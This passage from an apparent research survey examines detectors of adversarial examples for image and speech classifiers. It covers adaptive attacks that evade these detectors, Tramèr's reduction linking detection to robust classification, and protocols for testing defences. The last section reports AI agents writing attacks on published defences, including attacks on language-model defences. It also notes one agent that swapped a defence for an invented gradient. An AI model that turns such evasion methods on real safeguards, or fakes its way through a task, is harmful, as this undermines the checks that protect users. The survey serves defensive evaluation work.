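The second is the number of PGD steps needed to change the label, which the detector counts once for a chosen target class and once for any other class. The detector rejects an image if $\Delta$ is too large or if either attack takes too many steps. An adversarial image must therefore be easy to attack again to evade the detector.

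Yu and colleagues showed the tension on 1,000 ImageNet images with an attack that lowered $\Delta$ while fooling the classifier. After about 100 attack steps, $\Delta$ had fallen into the range of clean images, but the number of steps needed to reach another class then began to climb. By 400 attack steps, the middle parts of the two distributions barely overlapped.

At its worst, the detector caught 49% of adaptive attacks on ImageNet at a false-positive rate of 20%. The paper presented this as progress, since earlier detectors caught none in the same setting. At these rates, if a million inputs included 100 attacks, the detector would catch 49 of them and raise about 200,000 false alarms.

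The adaptive attack behind that figure summed four loss terms, two of which needed approximate gradients. Tramèr and colleagues doubted that any search could lower all four at once. They also found that the missing sign step, described earlier as a fault in the designers' attack, affected the detector too. A confident classifier has tiny gradients, so without the sign step the detector's step count partly measures confidence and is a poor guide to distance. They thought the detector would probably have worked better with the standard version, which includes the sign step.

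Their own attack avoids the combined loss. It makes a very confident adversarial image $x'$ with 100 steps of PGD, then blends it with the clean image $x$:

$$x_\alpha = \alpha x' + (1-\alpha)x$$

Every blend is at least as close to the original as $x'$ is, so it stays within the perturbation budget. At $\alpha = 1$, the image is robust to noise but too far from the boundary. As $\alpha$ falls, the image approaches the boundary and eventually becomes too sensitive to noise. It often passes both checks at intermediate values of $\alpha$.

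They first tried 1,000 values of $\alpha$ for each image. This took several minutes per image, because the detector runs its own attacks every time, and sometimes missed a blend that a finer search would have found. Binary search solved both problems. If the blend resists noise but lies too far from the boundary, the search moves it towards the clean image. If noise changes the prediction too much, the search moves it back towards $x'$. If the blend fails both checks, the attack starts again with a new $x'$.

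Within the original budgets, this reduced accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector caught none of the images. The tension Yu and colleagues measured was real for their attack, which kept pushing images deeper into the wrong class, but images pushed less far could still evade the detector.

An image's closeness to a decision boundary is also an ambiguous sign. The consistent-prediction method described under confidence cut-offs makes the opposite check, rejecting an image if a short attack can change its label. The right check depends on how the classifier was trained. Clean images lie close to a boundary in an ordinary network, but adversarial training pushes the boundary away from them, so an image near one becomes suspicious.

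### The opening of a recording

For speech, a detector can compare an input with part of itself. In *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2018) first tried audio versions of squeezing, such as rounding the waveform, smoothing it and lowering its sampling rate, but attacks designed for such defences got past them. They then built the detector mentioned earlier, which uses the order of the words. It compares a transcript of the first part of a recording, often half, with the start of the full transcript.

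Suppose someone says "please turn the kitchen light off", and an attack alters the recording so that the system hears "open front door now please thanks". Given only the first half of the altered recording, the system might transcribe "please turn the". The full transcript begins "open front door", so all three words differ and the word error rate is 100%. For the clean recording, the two openings might differ by at most one word in three. An attack on the whole recording does not require the first half to produce the attacker's words when played alone.

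The detector's AUC was 0.930 on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, and 0.936 on Mozilla's Common Voice. Yang and colleagues ran several adaptive attacks and concluded that the detector resisted them.

Tramèr and colleagues noticed that these attacks sometimes failed even with no limit on the distortion. That is a warning sign that the attack itself is flawed, because without a limit an attacker could replace the recording with another one. They suspected that the two terms in the loss were weighted wrongly, but their own attack succeeded with equal weights. The designers hadn't released their attack code, so the cause of the failure remains unknown.

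The hardest version of the detector to evade picks the length of the opening at random, between 20% and 80% of the recording. Tramèr and colleagues attacked openings of a quarter, a half and three quarters of the recording at the same time, and found that the resulting recording also evaded the detector at lengths in between. The median distortion for this attack, given earlier, was 46, compared with 41 for the undefended system, a rise of only about 12%.

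In a stricter version, which they left as an exercise, the detector transcribes both halves separately and checks that together they match the full transcript. An attacker could respond by adding another loss term, for the second half. This might require more distortion, since each half would have to produce its share of the phrase without help from the other.

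## What a claimed detection rate implies for classification

Many detectors looked strong until someone designed an attack specifically for them, which can take months. Tramèr found a quicker way to judge a published claim. He proved that a detector robust to every change up to distance $\epsilon$ yields a classifier robust to every change up to $\epsilon/2$, with no loss of accuracy and no extra training data. The classifier is far too slow to use, but a reader can compare its implied accuracy with the best results for ordinary robust classifiers. If the implied accuracy is much higher, either the detector is an unrecognized breakthrough in robust classification or its tests overstated its robustness.

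### Building a classifier from a detector

Let $f$ again be the classifier and detector together. The new classifier $g$ receives a possibly altered image $\hat{x}$. If $f$ accepts $\hat{x}$, $g$ returns $f$'s label. If $f$ rejects it, $g$ searches the images within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that $f$ accepts, and returns that image's label. If there is no such image, $g$ guesses.

Suppose $f$ is robust at 8/255 on a clean photograph $x$ of a horse. It labels $x$ "horse", and it gives every image within 8/255 of $x$ either the label "horse" or a rejection. An attacker now changes $x$ by up to 4/255 and sends the result, $\hat{x}$. If $f$ accepts $\hat{x}$, the label must be "horse". If $f$ rejects it, the search is certain to find an acceptable image, because $x$ itself is within 4/255 of $\hat{x}$. The search may find some other image $x'$ first, but by the triangle inequality

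$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \frac{\epsilon}{2} + \frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon$$

So $x'$ is also within 8/255 of the horse, and $f$ can only have accepted it as "horse". The same reasoning applies to every image on which $f$ is robust, so $g$'s robust accuracy at $\epsilon/2$ is at least $f$'s robust accuracy with detection at $\epsilon$.

The search makes $g$ impractical. An ordinary CIFAR-10 image file has 3,072 values, and each can move up to four steps in either direction, which gives about $10^{2931}$ images to check. Gradient descent would be faster but could miss acceptable images.

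Error-correcting codes work the same way. If the only valid messages are 000 and 111, a receiver can detect up to two flipped digits, because one or two flips never turn one valid message into the other. It can correct only one flipped digit, by choosing the nearest valid message, so 010 becomes 000. Clean images correspond to valid messages, and attacked images to garbled ones.

Some known limits on robust classifiers carry over to detectors. For certain tasks, Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with high clean accuracy must have low robust accuracy at some distance. It follows that any detector with high clean accuracy must do badly at twice that distance. (Tramèr's paper prints half the distance here, but its theorem gives twice.)

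### Building a detector from a classifier

Conversely, a classifier robust at $\epsilon/2$ can be turned into a detector that rejects an image if any other image within $\epsilon/2$ of it gets a different label. Suppose an attacker changes an image of a horse by up to $\epsilon$ and the classifier labels the result "truck". The image halfway between the original and the altered version is within $\epsilon/2$ of both. The classifier labels this midpoint "horse" because it is robust around the original, so the detector rejects the altered image.

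This detector also rejects clean images that lie too close to a decision boundary. It accepts and correctly labels a clean image only if the classifier is robust on that image, so its clean accuracy falls to the classifier's robust accuracy. The leading CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench is 93.68% accurate on clean images and 73.71% accurate at 8/255. (The 75.28% given at the start is another model's accuracy under AutoAttack. An attack using BPDA has since lowered it to 73.10%.) A detector built from the leading model would have a robust accuracy with detection of 73.71% at 16/255, but it would reject about 20% of all clean images even though the model labels them correctly.

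### Checking a published claim

Papers on detectors usually report error rates, which a reader must first convert into robust accuracy with detection. The system fails on an image if the classifier mislabels the clean version, if the detector rejects the clean version, or if an attacker gets a wrong label accepted. Adding the three rates gives

$$A_{\text{det}}(\epsilon) \ge 1 - \mathrm{FPR} - \mathrm{FNR} - E$$

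where $A_{\text{det}}(\epsilon)$ is the claimed robust accuracy with detection, FPR is the false-positive rate, FNR is the share of adversarial examples that the detector accepts, and $E$ is the classifier's error rate on clean images. The sum counts an image twice if the classifier mislabels it and the detector also rejects it, so the paper's claim may be even stronger than the bound. An AUC alone isn't enough, because it doesn't give the two detection rates at any one threshold.

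The reader then looks up the most robust classifier known for the same dataset at half the distance. For example, Jayaram Raghuram and colleagues published a CIFAR-10 detector in 2021 and tested it against adaptive attacks with an L2 budget of 4.0. The classifier mislabelled 5% of clean images, and the detector missed up to 19% of attacks at a false-positive rate of up to 20%. Subtracting these three rates from 100% gives a bound of 56%, so the detector implies a classifier that is 56% accurate at an L2 distance of 2.0. The best one Tramèr knew of was 10% accurate at that distance, and he concluded that stronger attacks could probably break the detector.

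The same paper's MNIST claim has a more obvious problem. It implies 74% robust accuracy with detection at an L2 distance of 8.9, which is more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest digit of another class. An attacker allowed to make changes that large can often turn a 3 into a clean 8. The detector must then either accept the image as an 8, in which case the attack on the 3 succeeds, or misclassify or reject a clean 8.

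### Fourteen detectors, then and now

Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors and found that 12 implied a classifier better than any then known. Most of the papers had tested only fixed attacks. The table lists the claims on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet that exceeded the records of the time. All of these detectors appeared in earlier sections except NIC, by Shiqing Ma and Yingqi Liu, and one by David Miller and colleagues. The last column is an estimate from RobustBench's figures in spring 2026.

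| Detector | Claimed at | Implied accuracy at half the distance | Best classifier then | Still above the record? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CIFAR-10* | | | | |
| Yin, one detector per class | L2 1.7 | 90% | 66% | Yes |
| Feinman, density and dropout | L2 2.7 | 43% | 36% | Uncertain |
| Miller | L2 2.9 | 75% | 30% | Probably |
| Raghuram | L2 4.0 | 56% | 10% | Probably |
| NIC | 4/255 | 96% | 85% | Yes |
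| Lee, Mahalanobis distance | 20/255 | 81% | 59% | Yes |
| Li, generative classifier | 26/255 | 80% | 44% | Yes |
| *ImageNet* | | | | |
| Xu, feature squeezing | L2 1.0 | 67% | 54% | Uncertain |
| NIC | 2/255 | 68% | 55% | Probably not |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | 10/255 | 76% | 30% | Yes |
| Yu, noise and nearby boundary | 26/255 | 7% | 5% | Probably not |

RobustBench doesn't test at any of these half distances, but a model can't be more accurate at a larger distance than at a smaller one. Lee and colleagues' claim implies 81% accuracy at 10/255, but the best model has only 73.71% at 8/255. For NIC on CIFAR-10, a comparison with clean accuracy is enough, because no model ranked for L-infinity or L2 attacks labels even 96% of clean images correctly.

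Feinman and colleagues' claim is harder to judge because the original gap was only seven points. At an L2 distance of 0.5, the best CIFAR-10 accuracy has risen from about 80%, for the kind of model used in the survey, to 84.97%. A similar gain at a distance of 1.35 would close most of the gap.

The ImageNet comparisons have changed most. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, lists a 2019 model with 29.22% accuracy under attack at a budget of 4/255. That model comes from the same library as the survey's ImageNet classifiers. The best model now has 59.68% at that budget and 78.62% on clean images. Interpolating linearly gives about 74% at 1/255, above NIC's 68%. *RobustBench* has no L2 ranking for ImageNet, so the feature-squeezing claim remains open.

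Even if the claims by Feinman, Xu and Yu all fell below today's records, the claims for nine of the 12 detectors would probably still exceed them. Two of those nine were tested only on MNIST, which RobustBench doesn't cover.

Passing the check doesn't show that a detector works. One of the two detectors that passed was Roth and colleagues' noise test. Its implied accuracy at 4/255 was 66%, below the record of 79%, but attackers later reduced its detection rate to zero. The 66% seems to come from the designers' own adaptive attack. The detector would have failed the check on their much better figures for ordinary PGD.

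*A Few Large Shifts* (2025) reports that its detector raised robust accuracy under an adaptive attack from 55.88% to 83.08% on one adversarially trained classifier. If the detector had missed attacks independently of the classifier's mistakes, the result would have been 88.10%, so the same images tended to defeat both. At the usual 8/255 budget, 83.08% would imply a classifier with the same accuracy at 4/255. A straight line through the leading model's two scores gives about 84% at 4/255, so the claim would fall just within that estimate, provided that the 83.08% already counts rejected clean images as errors.

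The same detector raised another classifier's robust accuracy from 6.84% to 77.44%. This result is more surprising because almost all the robustness would have to come from the detector. The result would also pass at 8/255, so only a stronger attack could show whether it holds.

### Certified detectors

Certified methods come with a proof that no attack within the budget can succeed on a given image, so testing with a weak attack can't inflate their scores. Tramèr compared a certified classifier by Huan Zhang and colleagues with a certified detector by Fatemeh Sheikholeslami and colleagues on CIFAR-10. The classifier had 39% certified accuracy at a distance of 4/255, and the detector had 37% at 8/255. When both distances were doubled, the figures were 33% and 32%.

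The converse theorem implies that the classifier, which achieves 39% at 4/255, can be converted into a slow detector that achieves 39% at 8/255. Sheikholeslami and colleagues' fast detector came within two points of that. This supports the idea that detection is about twice as easy as classification, measured by distance, though the evidence is only one pair of methods. Tramèr also acknowledged that the reduction is less informative for certified methods. Anyone with unlimited time could certify a robust classifier by checking every image within the budget, so a slow certified classifier that beat the record would not be very surprising.

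A designer can turn a certified classifier into a practical detector by rejecting any image for which the certificate fails. However, the certificate can also fail on safe images. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) found that the false-positive rate of a detector based on random smoothing rose rapidly with the perturbation budget. The paper's own main detector caught nearly all attacks with small L2 changes, but it misses some when the budget is large.

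*Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples* (2025) proves that if someone alters a training image until the classifier mislabels it, then with a chosen probability, either the system rejects the altered image or the change was larger than a calculated minimum. The proof assumes a limit on how fast the network's internal features can change with the input. It also covers only altered training images, whereas an attacker would normally start from an image outside the training set.

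### What the reduction leaves open

The survey treats results on fixed attacks as estimates of the worst case, so a detector could fail the check even if its paper claimed only to catch oblivious attacks and was entirely correct.

Slow classifiers might also be easier to make robust than fast ones. Tramèr doubted this, because the main obstacle seemed to be a lack of data. Adversarial training already reaches 100% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 training images, and the difficulty is doing the same on new images. Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues had also proved, for a simple artificial task, that greater robustness requires more data however much computation is available.

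Later developments weaken the argument a little. The leading RobustBench model trained on 300 million synthetic images, so its designers did turn computation into useful data. But they did this during training, while the reduction uses its extra computation only when it labels an image. The leaderboard can't settle the question, because Croce and colleagues generally exclude defences that run an optimisation loop on each input, which would rule out the classifier in the theorem.

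The proof also needs a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, so it does not apply to attacks that cover part of an image with a patch. Researchers usually measure a patch by the number of adjoining pixels it covers. Two patches of 5 by 5 pixels in opposite corners of a CIFAR-10 image cover 50 pixels in total, but the smallest single square patch covering both is the whole image, or 1,024 pixels. The theorem also excludes stateful detectors because their output depends on earlier queries as well as on the image.

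### Theory since the reduction

The factor of two assumes that rejecting an altered image costs nothing. Chen and colleagues, whose consistent-prediction test is a practical version of the converse, worked out what happens when rejecting small changes counts as an error. Suppose the system must correctly label every change up to $\alpha\epsilon$ and may reject larger ones, and the detector rejects anything within $\delta\epsilon$ of a decision boundary. For two classes, they proved that a classifier robust at the following distance is enough:

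$$\epsilon' = \max\{(\alpha + \delta)\,\epsilon,\; (1-\delta)\,\epsilon\}$$

The first term keeps slightly altered images far enough from the boundary for the detector to accept them. The second ensures that an image an attacker pushes across the boundary stays too close to it to be accepted. With $\alpha = 0$ and $\delta = 1/2$, the formula gives $\epsilon/2$, as in the converse. In general, the best $\delta$ is $(1-\alpha)/2$, which gives $(1+\alpha)\epsilon/2$. For example, a system with an 8/255 budget that must correctly label every change up to 4/255 needs a classifier robust at 6/255. If the system may never reject an altered image, the advantage disappears. No better bound holds for every dataset and classifier.

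Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Two Heads are Better than One*, used the converse to build a defence whose rejection step works like the consistent-prediction test. In their main comparison on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, an adversarially trained network was 44.8% accurate without rejection and 63.4% accurate with it. But in a separate comparison of attacks, a network of the same kind with rejection was only 45.8% accurate, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

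Their full method also retrains the classifier on the unlabelled test images before labelling them, an approach called transduction. An attacker must then choose the altered images without knowing the final model. *Two Heads are Actually Better than One* (2024) reported that the method reached 81.6% at 8/255, compared with 71.1% for the best ordinary classifier it cited. Palumbo and colleagues also reported that rejection without transduction nearly matched the accuracy achievable at $\epsilon/2$, as the converse predicts. The original reduction assumes a fixed model, so it doesn't limit what transduction can achieve. However, retraining for every batch would take a lot of computation in a busy system.

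Outside classification, detecting attacks can be harder than mitigating them, which means answering correctly despite them. Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, proved the two equivalent for classification in their setting, where attacker and defender both have limited computing power. For generative tasks, where one input has many correct outputs, they constructed a case in which mitigation is possible but detection is not, assuming that certain cryptographic tools exist.

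An October 2026 revision of that work bears on whether slow systems have an advantage. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) proved in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* that a defence which computes more after seeing the input can be strictly stronger than every defence that publishes a fixed model. The proof again relies on cryptographic assumptions and comes from their work on generative tasks, so it is only weak evidence about image classifiers. But it does show that extra computation at the time of use can sometimes improve robustness, a possibility that the argument against the surveyed detectors has to discount.

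## Testing a detector before relying on it

Comparing a claimed detection rate with the performance of the best robust classifiers can expose an implausible claim, but a detector that passes this check may still be weak, and the only way to find out is to attack it. If an attack fails, either no adversarial example exists within the perturbation budget or the attack missed one, and the result looks the same either way. Two large re-evaluations suggest that published tests have very often missed adversarial examples.

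### Two large re-evaluations

In 2017, Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers. Six were much less effective than their designers believed, even against attacks made without knowledge of the detector. Against attacks designed for them, five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. Most of the papers had followed none of the five practices that Carlini and Wagner recommended: using a strong attack, showing that white-box attacks fail, reporting both error rates, testing on more than MNIST and releasing the code.

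Tramèr and colleagues estimated that the share of defences tested against adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They attacked thirteen defences from leading conferences, almost all of which had been tested this way, and cut the accuracy of every one well below the original claim. One design team didn't reply, and the rest agreed that the attacks worked.

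Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so the sample was not random. However, they chose them before attacking them and reported every result. They claimed only that the evidence for the underlying ideas was too weak, not that the ideas were worthless.

Their attacks used well-known techniques and were consistently simpler than the ones the designers had used. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

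### A test protocol

The lessons of both studies fit into a sequence of seven steps.

1. Fix the threat and the threshold. Write down the distance measure, the perturbation budget, what the attacker knows and how many attempts they get. Set the threshold on held-out clean inputs and then leave it alone, since changing it after seeing the attacks would tune the detector to those attacks.

2. Run strong oblivious attacks. Athalye and Carlini (2018) recommend more than 100 steps of gradient descent, perhaps 1,000, and warn against relying on the fast gradient sign method alone. Vary the attacker's confidence $\kappa$ too, because some detectors catch only examples that barely succeed. A detector that fails here needs no further testing.

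3. Attack the classifier and detector together, using the simplest loss that covers both. Include every change the system makes to its input. Add more terms only if the simple attack fails, because the cause of a failure is easier to find in a simple attack. If the system has many parts, look for the one or two that its robustness depends on.

4. Vary the search. Increase the number of steps until the result stops changing, restart from new random points, and try each wrong class as a target. If the attack still fails, try a different loss, such as feature matching.

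5. Try attacks that need no gradients, such as Square or the Boundary attack, and adversarial examples made for a similar model. These can succeed when the system's gradients are misleading.

6. Combine the results image by image, so that an image counts as robust only if it survives every attack. Check that each successful image is within the budget, and that the real system, with no part replaced by an approximation, accepts it and gets it wrong.

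7. Report robust accuracy with detection at the fixed false-positive rate, along with accuracy on clean images. Repeat the test at several budgets. Carlini and Wagner also suggest giving at least the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate, so that readers can compare detectors.

One of the simplest defences that Carlini and Wagner studied shows why the third step matters. Xin Li and Fuxin Li proposed blurring each image before classifying it, by replacing every pixel with the average of the 3 by 3 square around it. On MNIST, blurring stopped 80% of the adversarial examples that only just succeeded, and an attacker who didn't account for it needed about three times the distortion to succeed. But the blurring is equivalent to adding a layer at the start of the network. When Carlini and Wagner included that layer in their attack, they needed no more distortion on average than without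 blurring.

The sixth step can also change the result considerably. Suppose a tester has 1,000 clean images. The classifier mislabels 50 and the detector wrongly rejects 10 others, which leaves 940. The figures in the table are invented.

| Attack | Images it breaks | Broken by any attack so far | Robust accuracy with detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | 210 | 210 | 73% |
| Joint loss, 100 steps | 420 | 480 | 46% |
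| Joint loss, 1,000 steps | 510 | 560 | 38% |
| Every wrong class as a target, five restarts | 640 | 680 | 26% |
| No gradients | 150 | 690 | 25% |

The best single attack left 30% of the images unbroken, and all the attacks together left 25%. The attack without gradients broke only ten images that the other attacks had not. If it had broken 200, the tester should have suspected that the gradient attacks were failing and gone back to the third step.

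With 1,000 images, the 95% margin of error on that 25% is about 2.7 percentage points, and with 100 it would be about 8.5. This margin accounts only for the random choice of test images. A better attack could lower the 25% figure by much more.

Detectors that make random choices need repeated trials. If such a detector accepts an adversarial image in 30% of runs, and the classifier always misclassifies it, an attacker who can submit it ten times has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. For a stateful detector, the tester has to leave the query history switched on and report how many queries and rejections each success took.

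If a detector is combined with adversarial training, its final robustness figure should also be compared with that of adversarial training alone. Tramèr and colleagues found that many defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training by itself. If the attack used in training seldom finds adversarial examples, the network doesn't learn to resist stronger attacks.

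A weak baseline can make a defence look useful when it isn't. Arjun Bhagoji and colleagues reduced each MNIST digit to a few principal components and classified those. Carlini and Wagner found that a simple network given 25 components was nearly three times as robust as the same network given all 784. But it was less robust and less accurate than almost any ordinary convolutional network with no defence.

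Comparing figures from different papers can be just as misleading. In *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, Carlini says one common form of this is like claiming that a simple network is better than a ResNet because it scored 99% on MNIST and the ResNet scored 95% on CIFAR-10.

Outsiders can repeat a test far more easily if the designers publish their code. Seven of the ten detectors in the 2017 study had no public code, even after Carlini and Wagner asked for it. According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), the researchers who attacked nine defences in 2018 spent five times as long rebuilding them as testing them.

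### Signs that an attack has failed

Some test results are possible only if the attack is flawed. Athalye and Carlini list several. The clearest, already seen with the speech detector, is an attack that fails even with no limit on how much it can change the input. Without that limit, an attacker can submit any clean image of another class, and a usable detector accepts most of these, so robust accuracy should fall to zero unless the attack's search gets stuck.

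An L-infinity budget of 0.5 is enough for a similar check on an ordinary classifier. The attacker can turn every image the same grey, so accuracy with ten equally common classes can't exceed 10%. But a detector might reject the grey image, so a tester should let the attacker change pixels across their full range.

Robust accuracy also can't rise as the budget grows, because a larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does. If a plot of accuracy against budget rises anywhere, the attack at the larger budget missed adversarial examples that were found at the smaller one.

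An attacker who knows about the detector can always ignore it and run the oblivious attack, so an adaptive attack that does no better is a warning sign, and one that does worse has certainly failed. For the detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality, a high-confidence oblivious attack beat the designers' adaptive one. White-box attacks should likewise do at least as well as black-box ones, and attacks with many steps at least as well as those with one.

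Good results on MNIST alone may not carry over to other datasets, even if the attack used in the test was sound. Carlini and Wagner found that detectors tested only on MNIST typically did badly on CIFAR-10. Some couldn't produce an accurate CIFAR-10 classifier, some failed to catch even the fast gradient sign method, and the rest were weaker than other detectors. A detector can depend on MNIST's blank borders or its nearly black-and-white pixels. Carlini and Wagner considered CIFAR-10 a reasonable test in 2017, but thought harder datasets such as ImageNet might become necessary.

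*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* includes many of these points in a checklist, but describes the items as neither necessary nor sufficient. A useless defence could probably satisfy all of them, and some of the strongest defences, including the adversarially trained networks of Mądry and colleagues, do not satisfy every item.

### Planting an adversarial example

A tester can also check an attack directly, as Zhang and colleagues did with the multi-scale ensemble, by running it on a system known to be vulnerable. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) do this by rebuilding the classifier's last layer so that every test image has an adversarial example within the budget. If the attack can't find these examples, its failure on the original system is poor evidence of robustness.

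Their binarization test, so called because it reduces the problem to two classes, starts with two sets of randomly altered copies of a clean image $x$:

$$X_{\text{in}} = \{x\} \cup \{\hat{x} : d(x,\hat{x}) < \xi\epsilon\}, \qquad X_{\text{edge}} = \{\hat{x} : d(x,\hat{x}) = \epsilon\}$$

Here $\xi$ is a number between 0 and 1, and each set contains a limited number of random samples. The tester trains a new last layer to label the first set 0 and the second set 1, keeping the rest of the network unchanged. If the layer separates the two sets perfectly, every copy in $X_{\text{edge}}$ is an adversarial example for $x$. If no layer can do this, the tester skips the image.

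For a budget of 8/255 and $\xi = 0.5$, the tester might make 500 copies of a horse image with changes smaller than 4/255 and one copy with a change of exactly 8/255. The new network labels the clean image 0 and the last copy 1. The attack succeeds if it finds any image within the budget that the network labels 1. Its score is the share of test images on which it succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.95.

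The test is informative only if it is hard enough. To check the difficulty, the tester also tries random changes, about as many as the attack makes queries. If random changes succeed almost as often as the attack, a high score means little. Adding copies to $X_{\text{in}}$ makes the test harder, and adding them to $X_{\text{edge}}$ makes it easier. Zimmermann and colleagues advise starting with the hardest version and making it easier until the attack nearly always succeeds, then comparing the attack with random changes.

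Researchers checked on one defence whether stronger attacks do better on harder tests. Three attacks had reduced the defence's accuracy to 32.3%, 8.2% and 0.7%. As the test got harder, the first two attacks began to fail it, while the third and strongest kept a perfect score.

### The inverted test for detectors

Detectors need two versions of the test. In the regular version, the tester redraws the copies in $X_{\text{edge}}$ until the detector accepts them, which guarantees that an undetected adversarial example exists. Feature matching needs an image to copy, so the tester adds accepted samples from outside the budget and trains the new layer to label them 1 as well.

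An attack that ignores the detector can still pass the regular version, because the detector was tuned for the original classes and may rarely reject anything in the new two-class problem. The inverted version therefore reverses the detector's decision. The tester fills $X_{\text{edge}}$ with copies that the detector rejects, and the attack must find an image that is both misclassified and rejected. An attack that properly accounts for the detector should pass both versions. An attack that passes only one is probably targeting the classifier alone.

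Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of thirteen published defences, three of them detectors. The evaluations of eleven defences failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two.

One of the two was a classifier by Sarkar and colleagues, with a reported accuracy of 60.15% under attack. The original attack scored only 0.04 because a bug let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack. After Zimmermann and colleagues fixed the bug and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack scored 1.0 and cut the classifier's accuracy to 1% or less.

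The other was a detector that examines the classifier's internal activations. Its designers had attacked only the classifier, and their attack scored 0.26 on the regular test and 0.63 on the inverted one. An attack that combined misclassification with feature matching scored 0.99 and cut robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

Two faulty evaluations passed the test. In the first, of the EMPIR ensemble, the attack worked, but the designers had aimed it away from the network's own answer instead of the true label. When the network was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected it. The test can't catch this mistake because the rebuilt classifier always labels the clean image correctly. In the second evaluation, the test was too easy, since random changes succeeded more than 75% of the time.

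An attack that fails the test can still be useful. Four of the improved attacks that broke these defences scored below 0.95, including the one used against trapdoors, so even stronger attacks may exist. All thirteen defences were weak, so we can't tell from the study how often the test would fail a sound evaluation of a robust defence. But the improved attacks passed for the other nine defences, so a good attack can usually pass.

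The test is easiest to apply to classifiers with an ordinary linear last layer. Systems based on nearest neighbours need a modified version, and it may be impossible to build one for some generative classifiers.

### How much of the testing can be automated

Some of this work is easy to automate. AutoAttack needs no manual tuning, and Maura Pintor and colleagues have built indicators that flag faults such as vanishing gradients while an attack runs. Choosing a loss that fits the defence is the hard part, which is why Tramèr and colleagues said that adaptive attacks could not be automated.

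Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, give a recent example of a standard attack suite missing the point of a defence. The defence adds a "dummy" partner for each class, so a ten-class network has 20 logits. Training steers attacked horses towards "dummy horse", and the system then reports "dummy horse" as "horse". If an attacked image has logits of 3 for "horse", 6 for "dummy horse" and 4 for "truck", the system still answers "horse". A standard attack tries only to get some other logit above the one for "horse", and "dummy horse" meets that goal. With $K$ real classes and the dummy for class $y$ numbered $y+K$, a real success requires

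$$\max\left(Z(x')_y,\, Z(x')_{y+K}\right) < \max_{i \notin \{y,\, y+K\}} Z(x')_i$$

One such defence kept 58.61% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at the 8/255 budget, but only 29.52% under an attack that lowered both "horse" logits. In a separate comparison, accuracy was 35.60% after 100 untargeted steps and 26.42% after 1,000 steps that included targeted attacks. A detector can make a standard attack fail in the same way, because it may reject an image that the attack has moved out of the correct class.

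AI agents can read a defence's code and write a loss to suit it, which a fixed suite can't do. AutoAdvExBench, the benchmark described earlier, measures how well they do this. To build it, Carlini and colleagues searched more than 600,000 papers and selected 211 with a suitable defence and public code. They got the defences from only 46 of these papers to run. For each defence, an agent has to alter 1,000 images within a fixed budget, and it succeeds if the defence's accuracy on them is less than half its accuracy on clean images.

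The final version of the paper reports much better results than the early ones above. Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, broke 30% of the real implementations and 79% of the teaching exercises. Carlini and colleagues also combined several agents, which together broke 37% of the implementations and 87% of the exercises. Nobody seems to have published scores for 2026 models.

Much of the difficulty was in getting the defences to run rather than in designing attacks. The early agents worked in four stages: run the defence, make it differentiable, try a one-step attack, then extend it to many steps. The best of them on real code completed the first stage for 31 of the 51 implementations, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the fourth for 11. Half of its 40 failures were therefore failures to run the defence. None of the early agents broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of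 TensorFlow, mainly because they kept calling functions that this version doesn't have.

The later failures were closer to the problem Tramèr and colleagues had in mind. Some agents produced gradients that didn't point in a useful direction. In one case, an agent replaced a whole defence with an invented gradient that just added up the pixels. When a defence obstructed its gradients, the agents never found the right fix.

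Designers testing their own detector with an agent can give the agent working code, and often a differentiable version, so it doesn't have to produce these itself. The early runs cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, so designers can afford to repeat them many times.

Adaptive testing had already defeated published defences for language models. *Claudini* (2026) then reported that AI agents had devised attack algorithms for these models that outperformed more than 30 existing ones. The paper argues that defences should, at a minimum, be tested against this kind of automated search. Most of the gains came from recombining and tuning known methods. That may be enough to beat image detectors too, since Tramèr and colleagues used known methods to beat all thirteen defences they tested.

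A tester can easily verify an agent's success by measuring how far the attack moved each image and running the images through the real system. Failure is much weaker evidence, because even the combined agents failed on 63% of the real implementations in the benchmark. A designer whose detector survives an agent should therefore still run the binarization test on the agent's attack.
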